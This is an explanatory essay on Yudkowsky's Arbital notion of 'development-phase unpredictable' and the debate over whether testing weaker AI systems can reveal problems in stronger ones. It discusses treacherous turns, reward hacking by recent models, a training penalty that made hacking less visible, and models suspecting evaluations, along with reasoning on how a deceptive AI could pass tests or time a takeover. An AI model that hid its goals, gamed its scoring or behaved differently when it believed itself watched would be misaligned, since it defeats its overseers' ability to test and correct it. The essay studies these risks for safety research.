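# Arbital's "Development phase unpredictable": what an AI's builders cannot foresee about the finished system

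## What does "development-phase unpredictable" mean, and why might builders be unable to predict the finished AI?

"Development-phase unpredictable" is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build advanced AI systems that do what people intend and value. It describes a property of a finished AI that is allegedly hard to predict while its builders are designing, teaching or testing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, defined the term in a three-sentence entry, *Development phase unpredictable* (2015). He writes that several proposed safety problems are allegedly difficult because they depend on such a property of a "mature agent", and he gives one example, the "unforeseen maximum".

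The two sentences that define the term use "alleged" or "allegedly" three times. Yudkowsky only defines a category here, and he argues at length for the individual problems elsewhere. Whether a given problem belongs in the category depends on the arguments about that problem. The page doesn't discuss when capabilities arrive or in what order, though the word "phase" might suggest a theory of how AI progresses.

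The page was originally on Arbital, a website that its founders planned as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the team behind the discussion site LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages there, as they describe in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The page is now on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum.

The development phase is the time in which builders design, teach and test an AI, before it becomes so advanced or so free that they can no longer correct its mistakes. The mature agent is the finished, more capable AI they hope to end up with. An agent, in this literature, is a system that observes its surroundings, models the consequences of its possible actions, and acts. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent that maximises one picks the course of action with the highest expected score. A policy is a course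 of action, and a policy space is the set of policies that a person or an AI can think of and carry out.

MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, has a small example of how these fit together. A robot's utility function is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This works if the robot can only leave the cauldron full or empty. If it can also keep fetching water, it has a reason to keep pouring, because each extra bucket very slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, and flooding the workshop doesn't lower its utility. The utility function is the same in both cases, but the robot has a larger policy space in the second.

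Real AI systems need not contain an explicit utility function. Yudkowsky uses one anyway because an agent without consistent preferences works against its own goals. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for taxis between the three cities, only to end up where they started. An agent advanced enough to avoid such loops will behave as if it had a utility function, whatever its internal design. This is an idealisation, and the examples below rely on it.

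### The unforeseen maximum

People usually propose a goal for an AI because they can picture good things it would lead to. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* breaks this reasoning into steps. Let $U$ be the score the AI pursues and $V$ what its builders value. A builder considers some set of policies, $\Pi_N$, and estimates the expected score $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ for each policy $\pi$ in it. The builder finds that one policy, $\pi_1$, has the highest expected score, and judges that it would also be beneficial by $V$. Building a machine that maximises $U$ then seems like a good idea, since the machine will presumably do $\pi_1$.

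The machine, however, searches a different set, $\Pi_M$. This set contains $\pi_1$, but it also contains a policy $\pi_0$ that the builder never thought of, that the AI can really carry out, and for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1].$$

So the AI follows $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ produces much less $V$ than $\pi_1$, or causes harm, the builder has encountered an unforeseen maximum. The builder's estimates may all have been correct, but the builder mistook the best policy in $\Pi_N$ for the best policy available.

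Suppose the builders score an AI by how many smiles it produces, and they think of two ways it could do well.

| Policy | $U$ (smiles) | $V$ (what the builders value) | Considered by the builders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks well for people | 100 | +50 | Yes |
| Telling jokes | 60 | +20 | Yes |
| Drugging users so that they smile | 1,000 | −500 | No |

Among the policies the builders considered, $U$ and $V$ agree perfectly, since more smiles go with more value. The builders expect an AI that does tasks well, which is worth +50 to them. But an AI that can find and carry out the drugging policy will choose it, because 1,000 is more than 100. The −500 doesn't affect the choice, because $V$ isn't part of the AI's score. A weaker AI with only the first two options would have behaved as the builders hoped, so the problem can stay hidden until the AI gains new abilities. Arbital calls this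 a "context disaster".

The obvious fix, banning drugs, rules out only one policy. Any other policy the programmers didn't consider will still displace the good work if it scores above 100. In the version of the story Yudkowsky told at Stanford, the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and the AI instead alters people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

Yudkowsky (2016), in his talk notes, *The AI Alignment Problem*, traces the smile goal to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, says Hibbard suggested in 2001 training a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to bring about as much positive emotion as possible. Soares objects that the easiest way to trigger such a recogniser is to mass-produce animatronic figures that imitate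 happiness, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged.

Arbital's main case is more instructive, because the researcher in question had already looked for loopholes. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, proposed rewarding an agent whenever it learns to compress its record of past observations. Compression here is a stand-in for understanding. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula, yet with it one can write down the paths of a great many falling apples in far fewer bits than a list of their positions would take. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, made the reward proportional to the number of bits saved, and defined how interesting some data $D$ are to an observer in state $O(t)$ as

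$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t},$$

where $B$, the "subjective beauty" of the data, is greater the more briefly the observer can encode them. Interest is thus the steepness of the learning curve. He argued that science, art and music are by-products of this drive.

Schmidhuber saw that a carelessly defined reward would be maximized by useless behavior. An agent rewarded for having a compressible history could stay in the dark, and one rewarded for novelty could watch a screen of white noise forever. His formula rewards neither behavior, because in both cases the agent has nothing further to learn.

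He presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The science writer Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, thought it was probably the best talk. In the question period, by Arbital's account, Yudkowsky described a better way to earn the reward: build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of 1s and 0s, shows the result to the AI, and then reveals the key. If the stream is a million 1s and the key is 256 bits long, the encrypted stream looks like noise without the key and takes about a million bits to store. With the key, a short program reproduces all of it, so the agent saves nearly a million bits at once. The device can then repeat this with a new key, whereas the law of gravity can be discovered only once. The encrypted stream also avoids the two cases Schmidhuber had ruled out, white noise and darkness, because it looks like white noise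 until the key is revealed and then becomes almost as simple as darkness.

The case is weak evidence that a leading researcher mistook one simple formula for the whole of morality. The accounts of the exchange come from Yudkowsky's side, and Khan's notes on the talk do not mention it. Arbital also reports that Schmidhuber offered compression gain as the "best and most moral utility function" for an AI, but his papers claim less. In 2008 he wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems given from outside, and he presented curiosity as an aid for when outside rewards are rare. The 2007 paper combines an external and an internal reward, for instance by adding them, and sets aside the worry that curiosity may "kill the cat". The case seems stronger as an argument about where the formula's maximum lies. Adding an external reward would not obviously help if the encryption-key trick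 can make the internal one as large as the agent likes. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, presented at a conference on general AI, Looks (2010) made a related point, which he credited to Rayhawk, that not everything interesting by Schmidhuber's definition interests humans.

Soares argues that the overlooked policy tends to be bad because a simple goal leaves out most of what people care about, and hard optimisation tends to push whatever is left out to an extreme. He imagines possible outcomes along three axes: how many human-shaped objects show what looks like happiness, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. Hibbard's goal includes only the first. The count is highest when the objects are tiny, and the smallest things that can imitate a smile have little moral worth. In linear programming, where both the goal and the constraints are linear,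 a maximum provably lies at a corner of the permitted region. Soares claims only an intuitive similarity between this result and real-world goals, so his argument depends on how well that similarity holds.

Bias in human imagination may make the problem worse. Arbital suggests that people looking for ways to achieve $U$ automatically look for normal ones that they would like. On this account, Schmidhuber thought of art and science before encrypted streams because art and science appealed to him. If so, bad policies are over-represented among the policies in $\Pi_M$ that are missing from $\Pi_N$.

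### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Yudkowsky's page gives only one example, but his definition also fits ontology identification, a problem from the same literature in which the builders cannot foresee the concepts that the mature agent will use to describe the world. An ontology is a list of the basic kinds of thing that a model of the world contains. Soares credits Peter de Blanc with introducing the problem in 2011.

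Soares illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to produce diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. At first, both the programmers and the AI treat atoms as the basic constituents of matter. The programmers label training examples by how much diamond each contains, and they hard-code a tool that finds the carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world. Later the AI discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

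The AI's next actions are hard to predict. Suppose it now gives 99.9 per cent probability to worlds made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Every action scores zero diamonds in those worlds, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.1 per cent, the far-fetched possibilities in which basic carbon atoms exist somewhere. In an unforeseen maximum, the AI would find a clever new way of making diamonds, but here its score no longer tracks diamonds at all.

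The AI should count nuclei with six protons as carbon, but the programmers in the story could not have specified this because they did not know about protons. Today's programmers do, so they would not make this exact mistake, but they could make a similar one about something nobody has discovered yet. An AI might also reorganise its internal model just to compute more efficiently, long before it learns any new physics, and a tool that relied on the old arrangement would fail in the same way. Soares raises the problem for an AI that learns its values from labelled examples, so replacing a hand-written goal with a learned one does not by itself avoid it.

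### Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict

A more general argument, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, underlies the unforeseen maximum. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would think of.

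Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers could not play that well. To build a program better than themselves, they had to give up the ability to foresee its exact moves, which Arbital calls Vingean unpredictability.

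Deep Blue's builders still knew something about how it would play, as a comparison with an imaginary program shows. Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. Even a crude forecast can be well calibrated, such as 5 per cent for each of 20 legal moves. Now imagine an opponent called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for any given move is the same for both programs, but you will probably lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

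The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should become more pessimistic about your chances, because it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you can relax, since the move was chosen at random and is probably poor. You know that Deep Blue selects moves for their tendency to win, but you don't know this about RandomBlue.

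### What builders can still predict

Yudkowsky therefore thinks people can know some things about an agent smarter than themselves, as *Vingean uncertainty* states explicitly. They may be more certain of the outcome than of the agent's moves. They may even be more certain of its methods than of its goals. For example, people who found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables could reasonably guess that it carries electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

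Builders may be able to predict that an AI will succeed by its utility function $U$ without being able to predict which "strategy or outcome state" will maximise $U$, which is Yudkowsky's own example in defining "development-phase unpredictable". Deep Blue's programmers could similarly predict a win but not the final position on the board. In chess that hardly matters, because every win is as good as another. The builders of the smile-maximising AI can predict that there will be a great many smiles, but not how the smiles will come about. Their values depend on how that happens, so predicting success by $U$ should reassure them only to the extent that success by $U$ is what they wanted.

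An AI also doesn't have to be smarter than its builders to be unpredictable, and being smarter doesn't always make it unpredictable. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. An AI that is less competent than a human overall can still surprise its builders if it searches a part of the policy space that humans handle badly. In a small enough domain, even a perfect player cannot surprise people. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has so few positions that a person who knows the basic strategy will always draw against such a player. The same agent can also be uncontainable in one setting and containable in another. A beginner cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

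Unpredictability depends on how rich the domain is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a domain as rich if using more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because one can explore it completely. A problem with a single good solution hidden among countless equally useless ones is not rich either, since a cleverer search may do no better than a human's. Human psychology and the physical world are both rich. In these domains, an AI may find strategies that people would not recognise, as well as ones they failed to think of. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the eleventh century looking at a drawing of an air conditioner. They would understand cooling a house with river water, but they lack the physics to see why the machine would work.

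Yudkowsky warns that even a small domain stays closed only as long as the agent cannot act outside it. A tic-tac-toe program runs on a computer in the physical world. In a deliberately absurd example, an agent that could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have options that are not in the rules.

So the claim is about particular properties of particular agents, and in some cases builders may be able to restore predictability by design. Several of Arbital's remedies for unforeseen maxima take roughly this approach. Conservative approaches confine the AI to policies near ones that people have already approved, instead of letting it search everything except a list of prohibitions. Limited tasks shrink both the goal and the space of policies that the AI must search. "Mild optimisation" has the AI stop at a good enough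 score, because the strangest policies are thought to lie at the very top. Arbital presents each of these as partial, since a policy with an adequate $U$ can still be bad by $V$.

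## Could testing during development reveal the problem?

The obvious precaution is to test an AI in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaves well. John Danaher, then a law lecturer in Galway, used this idea in what he called the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky answers the objection in Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page on AIs that work well until they gain new abilities or options.

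His answer concerns tests of outward behaviour, meaning the AI's actions and their short-term results. Such tests can fail for ordinary reasons. A project in a hurry may skimp on them, or the AI may escape its constraints through the people watching it. Perhaps no AI that anyone knows how to build can pass. Arbital compares this to writing a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts correctly. Nothing passes, and eventually someone lowers the standard. The main argument, though, assumes that the builders have a good test and that the AI passes it.

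### Two barrels

Yudkowsky compares the AI under test to a barrel of balls, A, and the same AI with more intelligence or more freedom to a second barrel, B. If you draw 1,000 balls at random from barrel A and every one is good, you can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of the balls in A are bad, but you can't put any such limit on barrel B.

This doesn't prove much by itself, because people reason from one barrel to another all the time. Physicists rightly expect an electron to have the same mass next year as this year. So Yudkowsky needs specific reasons to think the two barrels differ in a way that matters. He asks how surprised people should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if good results in development did not carry over to the real world. Those who expect alignment to be difficult would say about 1, and he groups their reasons into three classes.

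In one class, which he calls "more options, more problems", a goal that works well while the AI has few options turns out badly when it has many, often because of an unforeseen maximum. More options also worsen what Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. If $U$ is an imperfect estimate of $V$, picking the option with the highest $U$ partly selects for options whose value $U$ overstates.

Another class is the treacherous turn, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI works out that its builders' goals differ from its own, and it behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. In Arbital's version of the smile story, the programmers catch the AI tickling people and change its goal so that it stops. Later the AI learns about heroin. It remembers the tickling and expects that if it gives anyone heroin, the programmers will change its goal again, leading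 to far fewer smiles in the long run. So it gives nobody heroin and acts as reassuringly as it can.

"Revving into the red" covers the other things that go wrong when an AI computes harder. Suppose an AI favors simple explanations of the world, halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. An explanation that needs 100 extra bits is about $10^{30}$ times less likely than the ordinary one. But 100 bits are more than enough to describe a universe in which $10^{100}$ lives depend on the AI's next action. If the AI's utility function has no upper limit, that possibility outweighs everything on Earth. The AI acts sanely while it is too limited to think of such universes. Once it can think of them, they determine its decisions, even though nobody has changed its decision rule.

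### The formal version

Arbital puts the first two classes into a common notation. Set the scale of $V$ so that 0 is the value of never running the AI. At an early time $t$ the AI can choose from a narrow policy space $\Pi_1$, and at a later time $u$ from a wider one, $\Pi_2$. Write $\mathbb{P}$ for the AI's probabilities and $\mathbb{Q}$ for the builders'. At each time the AI follows the policy that it expects to score highest on $U$:

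$$\pi_t^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P},t}[U \mid \pi], \qquad \pi_u^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P},u}[U \mid \pi].$$

Now ask how much $V$ each party expects from these choices.

| | Builders, early: $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q},t}[V \mid \pi_t^*]$ | AI, early: $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P},t}[V \mid \pi_t^*]$ | AI, later: $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P},u}[V \mid \pi_u^*]$ |
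|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | positive | positive | negative |
| Treacherous turn | positive | negative | negative |

The rows differ only in the middle column. With "more options, more problems", the AI and its builders both correctly expect the early policy to turn out well. In a treacherous turn, the AI already expects a bad outcome, but the builders do not. In a fuller version of the formula, the AI expects its behaviour up to time $u$ to look good by $V$ but expects the total over all time to be bad, so any test that ends before $u$ will go well.

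The builders directly know only their own expectation, which is positive in both rows. The middle column describes what the AI believes, so in principle they could learn it by looking inside the AI. That would expose a treacherous turn but not the other problem, because in that case the AI has no bad plan at time $t$. To detect the other problem, the builders would have to examine the goal itself and work out what it would favour among options that don't exist yet.

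The smile-maximising AI shows how little the tests can reveal. While it can only do tasks or tell jokes, it passes every test, both before and after a worried programmer adds a penalty for drugging people. It couldn't drug anyone in either case, so the tests give no evidence about whether the penalty is enough. When the AI later gains more abilities, it can get round the penalty by altering people's brains instead, as in Yudkowsky's Stanford talk.

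Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the policy closest to the forbidden one that the prohibition doesn't cover. The penalty blocks one way of pursuing the AI's goal but leaves the goal unchanged, so the AI pursues it in a similar way that isn't blocked. An AI that needed one such patch will probably need others.

### Danaher's worry and the con man

Danaher worried that if an AI can fake good behaviour, no amount of evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky replied that this is true if "evidence" means the short-term consequences of the AI's outward behaviour. Suppose a stranger is going to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday can't reassure you, because a con man would hand them over too.

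Say you think there is a one in five chance that the stranger is a con man, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each five-dollar bill you receive multiplies those odds by the probability that a con man would give it to you, divided by the probability that an altruist would. Yudkowsky puts this likelihood ratio "in the vicinity of 1:1", so the odds are still about 1 to 4 after a hundred bills.

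The value of testing depends heavily on how close the ratio is to 1:1. Suppose a deceptive AI had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test. It would pass 500 tests with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence of honesty. The con-man argument therefore needs either nearly perfect concealment or, more plausibly, correlated slips, so that an AI that recognises one test as a test also recognises all the similar ones.

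Danaher developed his worry in the paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), which compares Bostrom's argument with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists say suffering that looks pointless may serve a greater good that humans can't grasp. Bostrom similarly says an AI that looks benevolent may have plans humans can't see. Both refuse to infer how things are from how they seem, and both appeal to a mind far greater than ours.

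Danaher considered two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd as Bostrom states it, since for all anyone could tell, Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already be waiting to turn on people. The other is that Bostrom is right, and people should be far more worried than he is and shut down AI research altogether.

Arbital answers that explaining the two cases takes very different amounts of ingenuity. Anyone can see why a con artist would cultivate a warm handshake, but it takes a strained story to explain why a benevolent God would create malaria, and nobody would have predicted malaria from benevolence. This seems right. It also deals with the self-driving car, since the con-man argument applies only to an agent that can model the people testing it. But builders then need a way to tell when an AI has become such an agent,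 and a clever one could pretend that it hadn't.

Yudkowsky allows one kind of evidence. Builders might catch an AI's first intention to hide anything if they record its thoughts from the very start on a medium it can't erase. He compares this to doing business only with people who have worn a thought recorder since birth. Bostrom, as Danaher quotes him, was more pessimistic even about this, because an AI that suspected surveillance could adjust its thinking, and the moment when it first conceives of deceiving anyone might be very short.

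### The first critical try

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. He writes that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Builders can learn a great deal from the survivable failures of weak systems, but not from a failure that kills them. They also can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them wrong, so whatever they teach it in safe conditions has to hold up in dangerous ones. He expects that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

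Yudkowsky thinks it would help to provoke the later problems early and study them in the laboratory, if builders foresaw all the dangerous ones, produced each in a realistic form, and found solutions that still worked when the AI was at full strength. He doubts that they can do all of this. His rough guess is that, if we know nothing else, we might suppose that deliberate deception falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear. About half of the problems would then appear only after the AI had begun to deceive its testers. The guess has no data behind it, but it does show why deception matters more than other faults, since once it starts, it makes the tests for all the others unreliable.

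Some problems may not occur in a realistic form early in development. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its makers until it believes it could. Builders could stage a toy opportunity and train the AI not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects such training to produce shallow, local fixes that fail in a much smarter system. *AGI Ruin* also casts doubt on reading the AI's thoughts as a test. Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Builders could avoid the second effect by recording the thoughts without training on them.

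He uses human evolution as evidence that good behaviour can break down late. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of history their behaviour was fairly well suited to this. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, they invented contraception and much else. This is a single case, and he admits that many people think training an AI differs from natural selection in important ways.

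The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide time into Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist having its goals changed, and After, when it could kill everyone if it tried. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, says that builders must align the AI Before, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions where they could never thoroughly test it.

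In the supplement's example, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could beat him up if he didn't. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different temptation.

You could try to simulate the real temptation, but you would need a theory of how Bob's mind works to know whether the simulation was close enough. An AI's mind may change a lot on the way to superintelligence, so the theory would also have to cover minds nobody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they couldn't test, as some designers of space probes have, but they think AI researchers lack the strong theories those engineers had.

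### Many Bobs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disputes the size of the step from Before to After. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he calls the book's view "binary" and says he thinks reality is continuous. AI has improved steadily, and its skills pass the human level at different times, so he expects no single moment at which Before becomes After. He argues that builders will get more than one chance, because smaller failures will come first and they can learn from them. He doesn't claim that AI will be safe by default, and he says that current alignment methods will not scale.

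Yudkowsky replied in the comments that you can observe your failures in Before, whereas in After failure "kills the observer". He argued that you still have to generalise across that gap even if the transition is smooth. Another commenter accepted that the gap exists but doubted that it matters so much, arguing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia and that an abstract argument can't show that AI is an exception.

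Barak answered by imagining a series of Bobs, in which one does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and an even later one might run a real town and then a province. For the book's story to come true, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last one became dictator. They would all have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else.

He imagines models $M_1, M_2, \dots$ of growing ability. He finds it implausible that some $M_n$ would care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and hide its intentions until $M_{n+k}$ could act. He doubts that hidden goals are likely, or at least that a model would pursue them so patiently that it left no trace. If models do develop a tendency to pursue goals covertly, he expects it to change gradually from one generation to the next and to show up in real accidents well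 before a catastrophe.

The replies under the non-review dispute this on several grounds. One commenter supposed that AIs above some level of ability $X$ can reliably hide their scheming, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level $Y$. Researchers could then study only the schemers below $X$, which hide badly enough to get caught, and would have to extrapolate from them to $Y$.

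Another commenter gave the example of an AI whose estimate of its own chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23 per cent. Its power grows quite smoothly, but nobody sees anything wrong for 22 days. If the builders tricked it into overestimating its chances by 5 points, it would act on day 18, and they would learn something at an 18 per cent risk of losing control. But if the AI waits for 99 per cent, the same trick would leave them facing an attempt with a 94 per cent chance of success.

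Barak objected that this AI cares only about escape and that it is alone. With many copies running at several companies, some would probably get caught even if each had calculated correctly. This is a fair argument against perfect concealment, and it has the same form as the one about the 500 tests above. It is weaker if the copies reason alike, since they would all wait for the same opportunity.

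Testing could also miss the problem without any deception by the AI. Suppose a weak model's goals differ slightly from human values, and it does mostly helpful work. Suppose alignment methods then generalise perfectly, so that a far stronger model's goals differ by exactly the same amount. The stronger model has options the weaker one lacked, and with those options the same small difference may be enough to lead it to get rid of people. This is another case of "more options, more problems". Developers who kept measuring each model's alignment would get no warning, because the measured error would stay the same.

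Several commenters also doubted that builders would make good use of the warnings. One described a company that sees a problem, invests too little in fixing it, reduces it without eliminating it, and then builds a stronger model in which the remaining misalignment is harder to detect. Barak accepts that people might explain failures away, and writes that if it ends badly, humanity will have had "many shots and missed them all". He and his critics agree that what builders learn from weaker systems must carry over to stronger ones, but they disagree about how much those lessons will help.

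### Is the argument testable?

Barak also calls Yudkowsky and Soares's view anti-empirical, because any evidence that alignment is going well comes from Before, and they don't believe it carries over to After. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the same complaint more strongly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for their company, Mechanize. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares never set out their premises clearly and offer no theory that data could falsify. The book relies on parables, they say, and one of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Their objection is about testability, so it would apply even if the step to superintelligence were large.

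Yudkowsky had already written a reply to objections of this kind. His dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* concerns a financier, Bernie Bankman, who has paid every investor so far. One speaker accepts the payments as observation and dismisses talk of greed as theory. Another, the Epistemologist, points out that a swindler would also pay his early investors to attract new ones. The payments therefore don't show whether Bankman is honest.

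The comparison is right about the payments, but it makes the pessimists' case look stronger than it is. People distrust Bankman because they have seen other schemes like his collapse, and an auditor could check his books. Nobody has seen an AI take over the world, so the initial suspicion has to come from the premises about goals and options. Researchers can test some of those premises on weaker systems. They can check whether training ever produces hidden goals, how well an AI hides them, and whether a safety method that works on one model still works on a stronger one. The results would be only indirect evidence about After, but they could make the whole argument more or less likely to be right.

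When Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his critics' expectations, one commenter said models would have to fail almost none of their safety tests and almost never delete a codebase or lie in their written reasoning. Alternatively, researchers could fully explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by today's standards. The commenter said either would shift their expectations substantially but probably wouldn't change their overall view.

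## Has the behaviour of real AI systems been predictable while they were being built?

Barak and his critics disagree about how much builders can learn from weaker systems. Since 2025 researchers have caught language models doing many things their developers did not want, which provides some evidence on this question. How far a case supports Yudkowsky's idea depends on whether anyone predicted the behaviour or only explained it afterwards, whether tests caught it, and whether a more capable successor would share it.

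### High scores that nobody intended

An AI is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring process. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in models from several developers. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up, without solving the problem.

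This is an unforeseen maximum on a small scale. The scoring code computes $U$, the evaluators want a solved problem, $V$, and the model finds a policy that scores higher on $U$ than any honest solution. Yudkowsky had named this kind of failure by 2015 and was right about the kind, but METR couldn't tell from that which bugs the models would exploit. Evaluators would presumably have fixed any bug they had foreseen.

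The models had understood their instructions. They showed that they knew cheating went against what users wanted, and they disavowed it when asked. A mature agent may therefore not behave better simply because it is smarter and understands people better.

Tests caught the cheating, but developers have not got rid of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a later evaluation that METR carried out on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

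### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm or social views. They call this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it in three families of models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

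The builders in these experiments know exactly what they taught, and the model needs no new abilities for the damage to appear. But it is hard to foresee how widely the training will change the model's behaviour. Developers can also easily miss the change if they test only for refusals, since such a model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

Work on explaining the effect came after its discovery. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads a prompt, could be used before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this holds for new models and new data, developers could predict where a fine-tuned model is likely to go wrong. Later builders may therefore be able to predict things that earlier builders could not.

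### A penalty that hid the behaviour

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky warned about training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts. In 2026 Google described a training run that fits this warning. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

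Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent over the run. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

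Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, about 11 of them silently. If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, it would hack 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. Google's researchers also examined the solutions, so they could see that the model had not improved. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model.

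A developer can also miss a property because nobody has built a test for it yet. Cheng writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not exist.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made the broader forecast in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. It then tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor a model. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's forecast, published before it took the measurements, was right about the direction of change but too cautious about the speed for some properties.

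### When a model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November 2026. In 96 per cent of cases, the version tested considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

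A clean test record can be far weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the scenarios it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, it would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting through 100 scenarios without misbehaving. If it suspected a test in 96 of them, it could misbehave only in the other four, and its chance of a clean record would rise to about 66 per cent.

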